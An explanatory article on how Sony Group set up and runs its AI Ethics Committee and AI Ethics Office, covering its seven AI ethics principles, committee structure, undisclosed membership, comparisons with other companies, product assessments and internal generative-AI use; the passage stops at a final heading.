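# The Founding and Structure of Sony Group's AI Ethics Committee and AI Ethics Office

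## Why did Sony set up an AI ethics committee?

The Sony Group AI Ethics Committee is an internal body of Sony, the Japanese electronics and entertainment group. It checks that the group's uses of artificial intelligence follow the Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines, seven principles that Sony published in 2018. Sony created the Committee in December 2019 and added the AI Ethics Office, a headquarters department that runs the Committee's daily work, in 2021. Most public information about the two bodies comes from Sony, mainly from company reports and from slides that its staff prepared for Japanese ministries.

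### A group of separate businesses

In 2018 and 2019 Sony was broadly six businesses (games, music, pictures, electronics, image sensors and finance) under one parent company in Tokyo. The parent was called Sony Corporation until April 2021, when it became Sony Group Corporation. The group had about 109,700 employees in March 2021, according to Sony's *Sustainability Report 2021* (2021), and only about 3,000 of them worked for the parent. Games, electronics and image sensors together employed some 71,100 people, finance 12,900, music 9,900 and pictures 8,000. Half of all staff worked outside Japan. Sony wrote that, under the structure it adopted in 2021, the parent leads and supports the businesses rather than managing each one.

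Sony's finance business has since left the consolidated group. Sony (2026) now accounts for its remaining shares in the finance company by the equity method, the usual treatment for a company that an investor influences but does not control. Sony's 2021 report defined "Sony Group" as the parent and the consolidated subsidiaries in which the parent held more than half the capital. By that definition, the Guidelines would no longer bind the finance business's staff.

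Sony's businesses used AI for very different things. In 2018 Sony used it in the robot dog Aibo and in quality control at its chip factories. Masahiro Fujita, a senior researcher in the headquarters office that first served the Committee, later gave the communications ministry an overview of the group's work, *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity*. His examples from Sony's businesses included three-dimensional video capture and the preliminary screening of home loans. The possible harms have little in common. A loan-screening model can turn away an applicant unfairly, whereas a faulty inspection model in a chip plant mostly costs Sony money. An image sensor that watches a street, like those Sony tested in Rome to find free parking spaces, raises questions about the privacy of people who never bought a Sony product.

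People at Sony have acknowledged the difficulty. Shiro Kambe, then a senior executive of the group, noted in *ソニーにおけるビジネスと人権* ("Business and human rights at Sony", 2022) that the human rights issues that deserve attention, and their weight, differ from business to business. His article appeared in the magazine of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician who leads AI ethics research at the group's research organisation, Sony AI, argued in its *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021) that ethical questions about AI depend heavily on context and that no simple checklist will ever capture them all.

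Principles can also conflict within a single product. Xiang explained that an auditor checking whether a system treats groups of people unequally has to know which groups the people in the data belong to, but privacy and discrimination laws make that information hard to collect and use. A company that promises both fairness and privacy therefore needs someone to decide how much of each a product requires. Sony's principles also had to be general enough to cover six businesses, so applying them takes a good deal of judgment.

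### From the Partnership on AI to the Committee

Sony's first public step was to join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation in which companies, academics and civil society groups develop good practice for AI. Sony Computer Science Laboratories, a research subsidiary, lists the announcement on its website under 16 May 2017. The subsidiary's president, Hiroaki Kitano, became Sony's representative. Sony says it was the first Japanese company to join. The Partnership listed Sony's interests at the time as collaboration between people and AI, advanced robotics, and commercial products with different degrees of autonomy. Sony later chaired the Partnership's working group on the social influences of AI.

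Sony then published the Guidelines on its website in late September 2018, as two pages of that year's sustainability report. In January 2019 the company adopted a new statement of purpose, to "fill the world with emotion, through the power of creativity and technology", and in March, according to Fujita, it updated the Guidelines to match. Japan's Cabinet Office published its Social Principles of Human-centric AI that same month, and Sony counts that text among the national initiatives it took part in.

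In November 2019, Sony announced Sony AI, an organisation with offices in Japan, Europe and the United States that would do fundamental research (Sony, 2019). Sony set up the AI Ethics Committee the following month. No founding announcement for the Committee appears to be public. The December date comes from Sony's August 2021 sustainability report, and the timelines in its later presentations give only the year.

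### What the Guidelines ask for

Sony (2022) listed the official English names of the seven principles in a presentation on its human rights work. The phrase after each name below condenses the test questions that Fujita listed beside the principles to help judge whether a product conforms.

1. Supporting Creative Life Styles and Building a Better Society: the AI should serve a purpose that society will accept.
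2. Stakeholder Engagement: Sony should share the possible losses as well as the benefits with those affected, and answer for the results.
3. Provision of Trusted Products and Services: developers should guard against recognition errors, misuse and abuse, prevent physical and mental harm, and check for weaknesses in the system.
4. Privacy Protection: developers should protect personal information and take measures against AI-related attacks and leaks.
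5. Respect for Fairness: developers should test for bias on sensitive attributes and consider a range of stakeholders.
6. Pursuit of Transparency: developers should describe the data and the models, and the grounds for a decision.
7. The Evolution of AI and Ongoing Education: Sony should develop the technology and its uses, and train people to build and use it.

The Guidelines bind all Sony executives and employees, including those at the film studio and record labels, when they use AI or do research and development on it. This group was small at first. About 2,000 employees used AI in some capacity in 2018, according to *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines*, a news report from that year reposted by S&T Office Tokyo, the Swiss embassy's science office.

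Sony did not start from a blank page. Sony's *ソニーグループのAI倫理活動* ("Sony Group AI Ethics Activity"), a set of slides that the AI Ethics Office made for the Cabinet Office, names four outside texts as references:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of researchers in California
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which Sony had already joined
- the Japanese communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI development
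- the ethical code of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's academic society for the field

None of the four was law. Sony also tied the Guidelines to its own documents, including its 1946 founding prospectus and the group's Code of Conduct. An employee who breaks the Guidelines therefore breaks a company rule, even if the conduct is legal.

### The reasons Sony gave

When Kitano explained the Guidelines to the press in 2018, he said, "Sony has to show a clear standpoint on the technology," according to a report that S&T Office Tokyo reposted. The reporter wrote that Sony's move came after similar ones by Google and Microsoft, and cited ethical concerns about companies processing vast amounts of data, often including customers' personal information. For its business, Sony also wanted to expand its use of AI beyond electronics into entertainment and financial services,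 where mistakes would reach customers directly.

The same article contrasted Sony's Guidelines with the principles Google published in June 2018, which named things Google would not pursue, such as weapons. Sony's Guidelines mention no specific field. Kitano replied that Sony had long had a principle of staying out of arms development. Any such principle is outside the Guidelines, which contain no list of forbidden uses. Anyone applying them to a proposed product has to ask more broadly whether society would accept its purpose.

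Caution was only part of Sony's motive. The OECD's *Sony Group AI Ethics Guidelines* entry reproduces the opening lines of the Guidelines, which include the aim of promoting dialogue with stakeholders and "the proper utilization and research and development of AI". Fujita's slides and the AI Ethics Office's slides both have a subtitle about accelerating AI development and use across the group. The office's slides also list what Sony hopes to gain from its ethics work: a competitive edge from responsible AI, lower risk, products that take everyone into account, and a position as a global leader in AI ethics. These slides date from after the Committee's founding, so they are better evidence of how Sony later justified the work than of what its managers intended in 2019.

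### What a committee adds to a list of principles

Sony seems to have published no separate reasons for the Committee when it was set up, so its purpose has to be inferred from later descriptions, which agree with one another. Fujita divided Sony's AI ethics work into seven strands. The Guidelines supply the norms, and the Committee is the governance structure for making people comply with them. The other five are education, rules and processes, pilot assessments, tools, and collaboration with outsiders. In its slides for the Cabinet Office, Sony defined the Committee as the organisation that considers in advance whether a use of AI fits the Guidelines, and then gives recommendations and support.

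The words "in advance" matter because Sony needed a way to review projects before they were finished. The 2018 news report had stated that Sony would not allow any development that broke the Guidelines to proceed, but Sony could enforce that rule only if someone checked projects early and had the authority to call one non-compliant. Sony has not publicly named anyone who did this in the fifteen months between the Guidelines and the Committee. On paper, the Committee filled that gap, with a chair picked by the chief executive and working groups that include staff from the businesses. It also gave the group one place to compare cases. Without it, the finance company and the games company could each have interpreted "fairness" in its own way without needing to know the other's interpretation.

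An internal committee has a weakness, since its members work for the company whose products they examine. Fortune's *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* (2021) described how critics had accused Facebook of steering its AI ethics team away from work on misinformation that might have slowed user growth, and had attacked Google for forcing out the researcher Timnit Gebru after a critical paper. These controversies show how internal ethics oversight can go wrong, but they cannot explain Sony's decision because both became prominent after it had founded its Committee.

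Unlike Sony, Fujitsu, another large Japanese technology company, chose external experts for its AI ethics committee. It announced the committee in September 2019, three months before Sony set up its own, to obtain objective, third-party evaluations of its AI ethics. Sony has sought outside views through the Partnership on AI, government panels and invited speakers. Those contacts can inform its Committee, but they do not give outsiders a role in judging Sony's products.

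### AI ethics as a human rights matter

Sony places the Committee in the history of its human rights programme. A chronology it presented in June 2022 begins with a Human Rights Office in 1987 and a group Human Rights Committee in 1995, which became the Diversity Committee in 2011. It also lists codes of conduct for employees and suppliers, followed by the AI Guidelines under 2018 and the AI Ethics Committee under 2019. In the same presentation, Sony named AI as a priority area for human rights, alongside the supply chain and diversity.

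Kambe explained that Sony's 2003 Code of Conduct commits it to respect internationally recognised human rights, and that Sony has a more specific policy for each high-risk area. The supply chain code covers factory labour, and the AI Guidelines cover AI. Sony checks its choice of areas through periodic human rights impact assessments with an outside non-profit organisation. The fiscal 2020 assessment confirmed that Sony needed to do more about the potential risks of new technologies such as AI, which it was already working on. It also raised a further concern that customers might use Sony's products to violate other people's rights. Since 29 March 2024, the group has also had a general Human Rights Policy that applies to all Sony companies (Sony, 2024).

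Sony does not always put AI ethics under the same heading, however. The 2021 sustainability report covers "Responsible AI" in its technology chapter, next to space communications and ecosystem research, and has a separate chapter on human rights. The heading shows how Sony presents the Committee to a given audience, but it is weak evidence of which executives the Committee answers to.

### Revisions since 2019

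The Guidelines contain a section on their own review, so Sony expected to change them. It appears to have made only one revision public, the update of March 2019, which it described simply as an alignment with the new statement of purpose. In October 2022, the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA listed the seven principles under their present names in a survey of its members' AI ethics policies (JEITA, 2022). The newest edition, *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026) ("Member companies' initiatives on AI ethics"), has the same seven, but its entry on Sony still cites the sustainability report of 2021 and may not have been checked recently. Sony AI (2025) is slightly better evidence that the Guidelines remain current, since it stated in January 2025 that Sony aligns its AI development with them.

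Sony has made its changes in the internal documents that support the Guidelines. It issued these documents in March 2021 to set out the requirements a project must meet, and it can tighten or adapt them without changing the principles. The growth in AI use at the company has since given it good reason to do so. According to an article by Sony's AI department in New Breeze (2025), the magazine of a Japanese telecommunications association, the chat tool that Sony offers to all employees had 50,000 active users in 210 group companies by August 2025. The department had worked with Sony's security, privacy, legal and AI ethics staff on rules for its use. The figure is not strictly comparable with the 2,000 employees who used AI in 2018, but it gives an idea of how many more people now work under principles that Sony wrote before such tools existed.

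## Who sits on the committee, and to whom does it answer?

The Committee answers to Sony's chief executive, who picks its chair. The chair appoints the other members. All of them appear to be Sony executives and staff, but no public document seems to name any of them.

### The organisation chart

Most of what is known about the Committee's make-up comes from a single slide that Fujita prepared for the communications ministry. The slide shows the chief executive at the top. Kenichiro Yoshida, who held the post at the time, is the only person it names. The CEO chooses the chair, and the chair appoints the members. Below the CEO are a steering committee and a tier of working members, who run the working groups. The business units and the headquarters departments that support them also send people to these groups. A secretariat at headquarters serves the whole structure.

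Two labels on the chart show that higher tiers delegate authority to lower ones, which report back to them. Sony has not published which questions the working members may settle themselves and which they must pass to the steering committee. The slides also do not define the steering committee's job, but its name and place on the chart suggest a small group of senior managers who set direction and handle difficult cases.

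The Committee's design was stable in its early years. The same chart is in another set of slides from Fujita's office. Both sets mention the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020, and use the name the parent company had until April 2021, so they probably date from between those months. The AI Ethics Office later reused the chart in its slides for the Cabinet Office, which include results for 2022, and changed only the name of the secretariat. No newer chart appears to be public, so any description of the Committee in 2026 relies on one that is several years old.

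### The chair

In September 2021, an expert panel of the communications ministry published interviews with eight companies about how they governed AI. Sony told the panel that the Committee's chair was a senior executive and the person responsible for AI governance, and that the steering committee and working members were together in charge of running the governance system. Among the other companies, Hitachi and the IT services company NTT Data were still deciding on their future structures, and the electronics maker OKI divided responsibility between the head of its innovation centre and the executive in charge of compliance.

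Sony's *Corporate Governance* (2024), a July report on how the parent company is run, defines "senior executives" as the CEO, the other corporate executive officers and anyone else with an important role in managing the group. There were 14, each with a one-year term, and ten more officers ranked below them. If Sony used the term the same way in 2021, the chair is one of the most powerful people in the company. Some senior executives run businesses and others work at headquarters, so the chair could in principle run a business whose products the Committee examines.

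According to the same report, Sony's board of directors decides basic policy and gives the CEO much of the power to run the group, and the CEO delegates part of that power to the other senior executives. The Committee's own chain of delegation starts at that senior executive level, so its documented line of accountability runs from the working members up to the CEO, and reaches the board only through the CEO.

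No public document appears to name Kitano as chair. He is a plausible candidate because he presented the Guidelines to the press in 2018 and was Sony's chief technology officer by 2024, but 13 other people also held the required rank in 2024.

### What Sony has not disclosed

Sony's *Sustainability Report* of 2021 mentions new jobs for experts in AI ethics, but its page on responsible AI names no chair and describes no membership. Nor does the human rights presentation that Sony gave in June 2022. Sony does not appear to have published any of the following:

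- the name or post of any chair, past or present
- the names, number or departments of the members
- the number of working groups, or their subjects
- how long the chair and members serve, or who can remove them
- how often the Committee meets, or any record of its meetings
- whether anyone reports on its work to the board

Sony discloses much more about some of its other internal bodies. In its 2021 report, it states that the Diversity Committee reports directly to the CEO. For the committee that checks its financial disclosures, Sony has named the departments whose heads are members, including accounting, legal affairs and internal audit. It has also explained how the CEO and the chief financial officer choose the members and approve the chair, and which internal minutes the members may read.

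Sony has not described a reporting structure for AI ethics like the one it has for information security, which is the closest comparison because it is also a technical risk that affects every business. Each business segment has its own security officer, who answers to both the group's chief information security officer and the segment's managers. The group officer reports to the CEO and meets with two outside directors every month. The full board gets several briefings a year.

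The board met seven times in the fiscal year to March 2024, and its subjects included the use of generative AI and Sony's strategy for it. According to the 2021 sustainability report, the board also receives periodic reports on environmental, social and governance matters. Its audit committee, made up entirely of outside directors, receives monthly reports on ethics and compliance. Any of these meetings or reports could cover the Committee's work, but Sony has not said that they do.

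More recent company reports add little. Sony's *Corporate Report 2025* (2025), written mainly for investors, has a page on the group's approach to AI. It names an AI Governance department, which works with the legal, privacy and security departments on rules for employees. It does not mention the AI Ethics Committee, although the same chapter describes another internal body, the Technology Strategy Committee. A report of this kind covers only what its editors select, so the omission is not evidence that Sony has closed the AI Ethics Committee, but readers cannot confirm from the report that the Committee still works as the chart shows.

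### The 2025 change of chief executive

On 28 January 2025, Sony (2025) announced that Hiroki Totoki, then its president and chief financial officer, would succeed Yoshida as CEO on 1 April. Under the appointment rule, the CEO names the chair, so if Sony still follows the rule, that power passed to Totoki on that date. If he named a new chair, that chair could appoint new members, so a change of CEO could lead to a whole new Committee without a board vote. Sony has not said whether Totoki made any change.

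Of the six corporate executive officers in July 2024, Shiro Kambe retired at the end of March 2025, Kazushi Ambe gave up his executive post to focus on Sony's internal university, and Kitano moved to the new position of Chief Technology Fellow. If one of these three was chair, Sony may have needed a replacement. The reorganisation also introduced new titles for top managers, such as "Business CEO" and "Chief Officer", and Sony has not explained which of them now qualify for the chair.

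The January announcement lists the new management team's duties in detail, but the list does not include AI ethics or AI governance. Among related areas, Toshimoto Mitomo, the chief strategy officer, took charge of compliance, privacy and sustainability, while Tsuyoshi Kodera, the chief digital officer, took charge of research and development, information security and quality management. Either could plausibly oversee the Committee, but the list does not show whether one of them does. Someone may also chair an internal committee that is not among their official duties.

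Yoshida at first stayed on as an executive chairman. In February 2026, Sony resolved that he would give up his executive post on 31 March and become chairman of the board, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Change of Representative Executive Officer* (2026), a summary of a company filing. The appointment rule gives the chairman of the board no say in who runs the Committee.

### How other companies arrange it

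Fujitsu's committee of outside experts differs most from Sony's. When Fujitsu (2019) announced the committee, it published the name and career of every member. Junichi Tsujii, who directed a national AI research centre, was the chair. The other members were a professor of intellectual property law, a journalist, a medical researcher and a former head of Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, with an ecologist as an invited expert. Fujitsu also published the questions they would discuss, such as the effects of AI on its employees and customers, and promised to share their views with its board of directors.

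In the 2021 ministry survey, Fujitsu said that its own departments examine each AI project and that an internal panel, with members from technology, legal affairs and the businesses, carries out ethics reviews. Its external body does not review individual products, so the internal panel is the counterpart of Sony's Committee. Sony has disclosed no external body.

IBM's AI Ethics Board is also internal. IBM's Japanese subsidiary said in the same survey that the board belongs to a higher body, the Privacy Advisory Committee, which defines the company's vision and governance for AI ethics. The AI Ethics Board identifies, reviews and approves the risks. Its two leaders in 2021 were IBM's chief privacy officer, an executive with authority over company policy, and a senior IBM researcher who specialises in AI ethics. The only qualification Sony has published for its own chair is rank.

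Panasonic, another Japanese electronics group with many operating companies, has the closest match to Sony's design. *AI Ethics*, a chapter of Panasonic's 2026 sustainability data book, says the group's chief technology officer set up its AI Ethics Committee and leads the group's AI ethics work. The members are staff in charge of AI ethics and people from related departments. Each operating company also has its own AI ethics staff, who work with the committee. When a project is extremely high-risk, the committee proposes countermeasures and reports them to its chair and the operating company. The chapter describes no report to the board, so Panasonic has disclosed no more than Sony on that point.

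Panasonic says it will continue to work on AI ethics with its car-systems business, in which it reduced its holding to 20 percent in December 2024. Sony has not said whether people from its finance business, which it no longer consolidates, still take part in the working groups.

SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms company, improves on Sony's disclosure simply by stating which post chairs its AI Ethics Committee, so an outsider can find out who the chair is. SoftBank's *AI Ethics and Governance Framework* identifies the chair as the senior director of the digital governance division. That job is in the IT strategy division, so SoftBank's chair probably ranks well below Sony's.

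### Insiders as judges

Much of the knowledge needed to judge a product exists only inside the company, including which data went into a model, what an image sensor records and discards, and how customers are likely to use the product. Working members from the business units either know this already or can ask a colleague. They can also examine a product while it is still secret and easy to change, whereas an outside panel would need access to confidential plans. A chair from the top tier of executives can argue with the head of a business as an equal, which would be hard for a professor who visits a few times a year.

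The same people have reasons to be lenient. According to Sony's 2024 governance report, senior executives' annual bonuses could in principle range from nothing to twice a standard amount, depending partly on measures such as the operating profit of the group or of their own business. A chair who delays a profitable product may therefore be cutting a close colleague's pay, or their own. The bonus also depended on a sustainability rating covering social and environmental work, which could reward an executive for handling AI carefully, but Sony's published examples of what the rating includes do not mention AI ethics. The chair also owes the position to the CEO, and Sony has published no rule protecting a chair who gives unwelcome advice.

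Sony has worked on AI ethics with at least one other company, Microsoft. The longer slides from Fujita's office describe a joint project to build a management structure and an assessment process for AI ethics, in connection with Sony's IMX500 image sensor. Microsoft could bring experience from its own reviews, but it was also Sony's partner in developing AI for the sensor and had an interest in the sensor's success. It therefore lacked the kind of independence Fujitsu sought when it appointed a journalist and a former consumer regulator.

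Sony could keep relying on insiders and still make the membership public. IBM, Panasonic and SoftBank also have internal bodies, and all three have disclosed who leads them. Sony could also gain an independent voice while keeping its product reviews in-house. It could have outside experts advise the board, as Fujitsu does, or assign one or two outside directors to follow the Committee's work, as it already does for information security. Either change would leave the organization chart below the CEO as it is.

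## What does the AI Ethics Office do, and how has it changed?

The AI Ethics Office runs the Committee's daily work and advises Sony's businesses on AI ethics. Sony set it up in 2021, and it replaced the AI Collaboration Office as the Committee's secretariat. By March 2025 Sony Group had an AI Governance Office, which is probably the same department under a new name.

### The AI Collaboration Office

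Fujita was a vice president in the AI Collaboration Office and a director of Sony AI, so the first secretariat had a link to the group's AI researchers. The office tried out assessments on real cases and used the results to draft rules.

Fujita's office also matched the Guidelines to technical methods that developers could use. For privacy, it suggested differential privacy, which adds random noise so that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a particular person's data was included. For transparency, it suggested Grad-CAM and LIME, two techniques for estimating which parts of an input, such as an area of a photograph, most influenced a model's output. For fairness, the office called for ways to check a system and for better databases, but did not name a specific tool.

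To be accountable, the office said, Sony should explain a product's benefits and risks to the people affected and win their acceptance before launch. After an incident, it should find the cause, establish who was responsible, explain what happened, and apologize and pay compensation if necessary. Developers therefore had to plan ahead, for example by keeping logs and enough information to reproduce a fault. The office also listed documents that would help with these explanations, including a "model card" on a model's performance and a "data card" on how developers had collected the data.

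### The move to the AI Ethics Office

Sony's timeline gives only the year 2021 for the new office. The AI Ethics Office must have started by September, because it was already the secretariat when Sony described its AI governance in the communications ministry's survey that month. Sony has not said whether it renamed the AI Collaboration Office or moved the work to a new department. Either way, the work carried on much as before, and the AI Ethics Office's slides for the Cabinet Office have nearly the same diagram of the assessment process as Fujita's.

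Sony established the AI Ethics Office to give all of its organisations specialist expertise on AI ethics, according to ESG News' *Sony Group Holds Fifth Sustainability Briefing* (2022), a repost of a company announcement. The announcement described the Committee as senior executives with diverse skills and backgrounds. Such a group would need specialists to prepare its cases. Electronics teams also needed help, because Sony made AI ethics assessments mandatory for their products in July 2021.

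The office's 2023 presentation listed four aims. Two of them, gaining a competitive advantage and leading globally in AI ethics, concern Sony's market position and reputation, so the office had reasons to help projects succeed as well as to find fault with them.

### The AI Governance Office

The AI Ethics Office was still using that name in 2023. By 7 March 2025, a membership list of the communications ministry's main AI panel described Shunichi Imada as head of Sony Group's AI Governance Office. The new name probably dates from between those two points, but no public document seems to explain when or why Sony created an office with that name.

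The AI Ethics Office has probably been renamed. Sony's 2025 corporate report describes an AI Governance department that works with the legal, privacy and security departments on rules for employees. Hirano and Oba's 2025 article on Sony's internal AI tools, *Efforts of Sony Group concerning Democratization of Generative AI*, lists the same three departments but calls the fourth "AI ethics". The two names probably refer to the same staff, though no public source appears to mention both offices.

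Sony may instead have merged the ethics staff with people who handled AI regulation or other risks, since "governance" covers more than ethics. It could also have opened a separate office and kept the old one. Both names were used in 2025, which fits that possibility, but colleagues could equally have kept using a familiar name.

### Training and support for the businesses

The AI Collaboration Office and its successor, the AI Ethics Office, offered employees an online course covering AI ethics, the Guidelines and data handling. They also listed symposia, lectures by outside experts and an internal website among their activities. The AI Ethics Office added a training course for business staff who carry out assessments. Sony has not disclosed how many employees have completed either course.

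The new course fits the way Sony divides the work. Sony told the ministry in 2021 that each electronics business unit had its own assessment staff, who could do much of the checking themselves. The headquarters office trains these staff and supplies the tools.

At least one large Sony business has planned its own governance structure. In the undated job advertisement *Senior Director, AI Governance*, Sony Interactive Entertainment, the company behind PlayStation, seeks someone to refine its existing AI policies and lead a committee of managers from several departments. The new director would also work with the "Sony AI Ethics team" on governance matters. With such a partner, the headquarters office could leave more of the detail to people who know games, but it would also have to keep the rules consistent across the group.

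### Representing Sony outside the company

The secretariat has dealt with outside organisations since its early days. Fujita's office listed among its contacts the Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI policy network and BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability. It also listed the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, where Sony was connected with a subgroup on AI and the pandemic. In Japan, it listed Keidanren and two government councils, one on principles for a human-centred AI society and one on carrying out the national AI strategy.

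The AI Ethics Office said it would use these contacts to get expert advice and study other companies' practices, then share the lessons within Sony. A company on a government panel can also influence the rules it may later have to follow.

In 2025, for example, Imada was Sony's member on the ministry panel that had published the 2021 survey of company practices. Several other companies sent more senior people, including Fujitsu's chairman and the president of IBM's Japanese subsidiary, but Imada had the most direct responsibility for AI governance. The panel also had a study group on AI governance. In October 2024, its members included people from Fujitsu, NEC, Google and Microsoft, but nobody from Sony.

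Sony executives outside the office also work on AI ethics. Sony AI (2022) announced that its chief executive, Kitano, would serve another three-year term on a Singapore government council that advises on the ethical use of AI and data. SXSW London's profile *Michael Spranger* says that Spranger, the president of Sony AI, contributes to Sony's overall AI ethics strategy.

### Alice Xiang's two posts

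Xiang runs AI governance for the whole group and leads a research team at Sony AI. The two jobs are in different parts of the company. The secretariat belongs to the parent company. According to SXSW London, Sony AI is a division of Sony Research, a wholly owned subsidiary that Sony established in April 2023.

In Sony AI's 2024 interview *Sights on AI*, Xiang said her first task was to build the research lab in 2020, and that her role quickly grew to include governance. When Sony AI announced the research programme in May 2021, it described her only as a senior research scientist. By September 2022, Sony was introducing her as a member of both the AI Ethics Office and Sony AI.

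In her governance role, Xiang works with the businesses to make sure they comply with Sony's AI ethics rules, and is responsible for developing policies and frameworks for assessing possible harms. Her research team originally concentrated on computer vision, particularly how to collect images ethically and how to detect and reduce bias. Her current Sony AI profile, *Alice Xiang*, instead describes the team's subject as responsible AI for creative industries and the protection of creators' rights, which is closer to the concerns of Sony's music, film and games businesses.

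Her governance title has also changed. Sony AI's *News* page still listed her as Global Head of AI Ethics in an announcement of 11 December 2025. *The AI Interview* (2026), in the June issue of AI Magazine, lists her as Global Head of AI Governance. The change came at least nine months after Imada appeared as head of an office with "governance" in its name. Sony has not explained how the two jobs are related. Xiang's global role suggests that Imada's office may be part of her team, but no public source confirms this.

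### Research and governance under one person

Sony AI's work on fairness testing shows how each of the two jobs can be useful to the other. In late 2025 it released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs of people used to test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups. Sony AI described it as the first publicly available, globally diverse dataset of its kind based on the subjects' consent.

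FHIBE relies on people's consent, which is one way to address the conflict between fairness testing and privacy that Xiang described in 2021. The dataset is also the kind of resource that Fujita's office had called for but could not name. A team developing a face-recognition camera could use it to check for differences in error rates before the product goes on sale.

When Sony AI launched the research programme, Xiang argued that AI ethics practitioners need to work more closely with researchers than practitioners in established fields do, because AI ethics is too new to have decades of research to apply. In 2024 she said that compliance and research were more closely connected at Sony, which could make it easier to turn the lab's findings into guidance. Product teams can also show researchers which problems come up in practice.

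Having one person lead both teams also has risks. She may favour the lab's own methods over better ones from elsewhere. The lab's researchers may hesitate to publish results that embarrass a Sony business if she depends on that business's cooperation in her other job. The two roles compete for her time.

Sony AI also develops products and technology for other parts of the group. In 2025 it announced new capabilities for Gran Turismo Sophy, an AI opponent in a PlayStation racing game, and a tool that helps sound designers search for effects. The Guidelines apply to such work, so the person in charge of AI governance also works for Sony AI, which she must hold to them. Sony could reduce this conflict by having someone outside Sony AI assess its projects, but it has not disclosed whether it does so.

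### What generative AI added

Until 2023, the office's published work was mainly about AI that Sony built into products. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, created a second problem for the office because almost any employee could now use AI at work without developing it.

In August 2023 Sony began the full-scale rollout of Enterprise LLM, its internal chat tool, which uses large language models. Employees use it to write reports, emails and code, translate text, summarise documents and come up with ideas. Hirano and Oba reported that by August 2025 it offered more than 130 models and handled over 130,000 requests a day.

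The number of users is less clear. Hirano and Oba first give 50,000 "active users", but later count 50,000 registered users of generative AI and only 8,000 who are active each month, so the larger figure probably refers to registered users. Even 8,000 regular users are far too many for a headquarters office to supervise individually.

Sony instead relied on general rules and technical safeguards. The AI ethics department helped develop them, partly to make sure employees used internal data appropriately. Sony does not appear to have published the rules. The department that runs the tool also uses AI to sort employees' requests by type, while keeping the users anonymous. This could help Sony notice new kinds of use, although Hirano and Oba present it as a way to understand usage and do not mention enforcement.

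The office's work also involves departments that report to different executives. Enterprise LLM belongs to the AI Acceleration Department. In its April 2025 structure, Sony put the technology organisation that includes this department under its chief digital officer, along with information security. Legal affairs and privacy are under the chief strategy officer. The AI Acceleration Department has targets for increasing AI use, so it has an interest in rules that are easy to follow. The ethics staff may sometimes have to argue for slower or more limited use.

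By the time of the article, more than 300 departments had run or were running trials to adapt generative AI to their own work, and 51 of the trials had led to tools in regular use. By comparison, Sony reported at least 100 AI ethics assessments in 2022. Trials are not finished products, but someone has to decide which ones need review, even if many need little or none.

Sony next plans to expand its use of AI agents, which can plan a task and carry it out with other software. Hirano and Oba list accountability for what agents do on their own as an unsolved problem. Fujita's office had wanted developers to keep logs so that Sony could trace a fault and establish who was responsible. But even if a log shows every step an agent took, it may still be unclear whether the employee who gave the instruction, the team that built the agent or the department that runs the platform should be held responsible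 for a mistake.

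## What can the committee decide, and in which Sony businesses?

The Committee checks assessments of AI products and can advise a business to fix a product or cancel it. Sony does not appear to have said publicly that the Committee can overrule a business that refuses. Sony has described mandatory assessments only for electronics, a category that probably includes image sensors.

### How an assessment works

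In 2021 Sony added AI ethics rules to the quality management system for its electronics products and services, the written procedures a product must pass before sale. Kambe explained that staff assess ethical risks at planning, design and verification. A diagram that Fujita prepared shows the stages continuing through mass production to sale. The Committee spans all the stages, and the assessment works alongside Sony's existing checks for legal compliance, privacy, security and human rights. Sony calls the approach "AI Ethics by Design".

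Before Sony launched the first Aibo in 1999, it assessed the risks of the robot's recognition technology as part of quality assurance. Fujita's office said this experience helped with the 2018 model. Using the quality system also meant that Sony did not have to create a separate approval route for AI.

Each electronics business unit assigns its own assessors, and the Committee checks their results and responds. Fujita's office listed a check sheet and worked examples among its training materials, but Sony has not published them or explained which findings send a case to the steering committee. Senior executives are unlikely to have discussed every one of the 100 or more assessments that Sony reported by 2022, so working members or the secretariat probably handled the routine ones.

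Specialists in other fields keep their existing duties. Sony told the communications ministry in 2021 that its departments' product security teams, organised under the international quality standard ISO 9001, also worked on AI security. According to Sony's 2021 sustainability report, privacy officers and legal departments at the group companies manage personal information, while a headquarters sustainability team monitors human rights risks. The AI assessment adds a check for problems specific to AI, such as a model that works better for some people than for others.

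### An illustration: a home security camera

Suppose an electronics unit wants to sell a camera that recognises household members and warns them about strangers. This example is hypothetical, and Sony has not published a real assessment. The questions below apply the tests that Fujita listed beside the seven principles.

At the planning stage, the team asks whether society would accept the camera's purpose. Most people would accept a burglar alarm, but the same camera could help someone monitor a partner's movements. Under the principle on stakeholders, the team also asks who the product could harm. The camera would scan the faces of visitors and delivery workers, who didn't buy it. The team can still change the design easily, for example by having the camera detect people without identifying them.

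During development, the fairness principle requires the team to check for bias on sensitive attributes. The team would test whether the camera makes more mistakes with darker skin or children's faces, and record where its training photographs came from. For privacy, it would check whether an attacker could extract personal data from the model. Fujita's office named one such technique, the inversion attack, which tries to reconstruct training data from a finished model. The office also listed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. An example would be a printed pattern that made the camera mistake a burglar for a resident.

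At verification, the team would apply the principle on trusted products by checking for recognition errors, misuse and harm. It would need separate limits for false alarms, which are a nuisance, and for accepting a stranger as a resident, which is dangerous. For transparency, the team would write what Fujita's office called a Transparency Note, covering the conditions of use and the ways the camera can misidentify people. The note might include a warning that the camera performs poorly in dim light.

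The Committee would check the assessment and might recommend that the camera keep face data on the device. If the risks remained too high, it could advise the unit to cancel the product.

The ministry's survey describes a rule, apparently Sony's, under which the quality assurance department checks progress at each stage and a product cannot be released until it has cleared the whole checklist. If the camera admitted a stranger after release, engineers could investigate with Grad-CAM or LIME, which Sony told the ministry it makes available for incidents involving image recognition.

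Sony's diagram ends at the sale, but Nikkei Asia's *Sony to review ethics of AI products to avoid social bias* (2020) reported that the reviews would continue after launch. Later checks matter for products that keep changing. Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020) reported that Aibo, one such product, can recognise up to 100 faces and continues to learn through the cloud. Sony has not said whether a major software update requires a new assessment.

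### Can the Committee stop a product?

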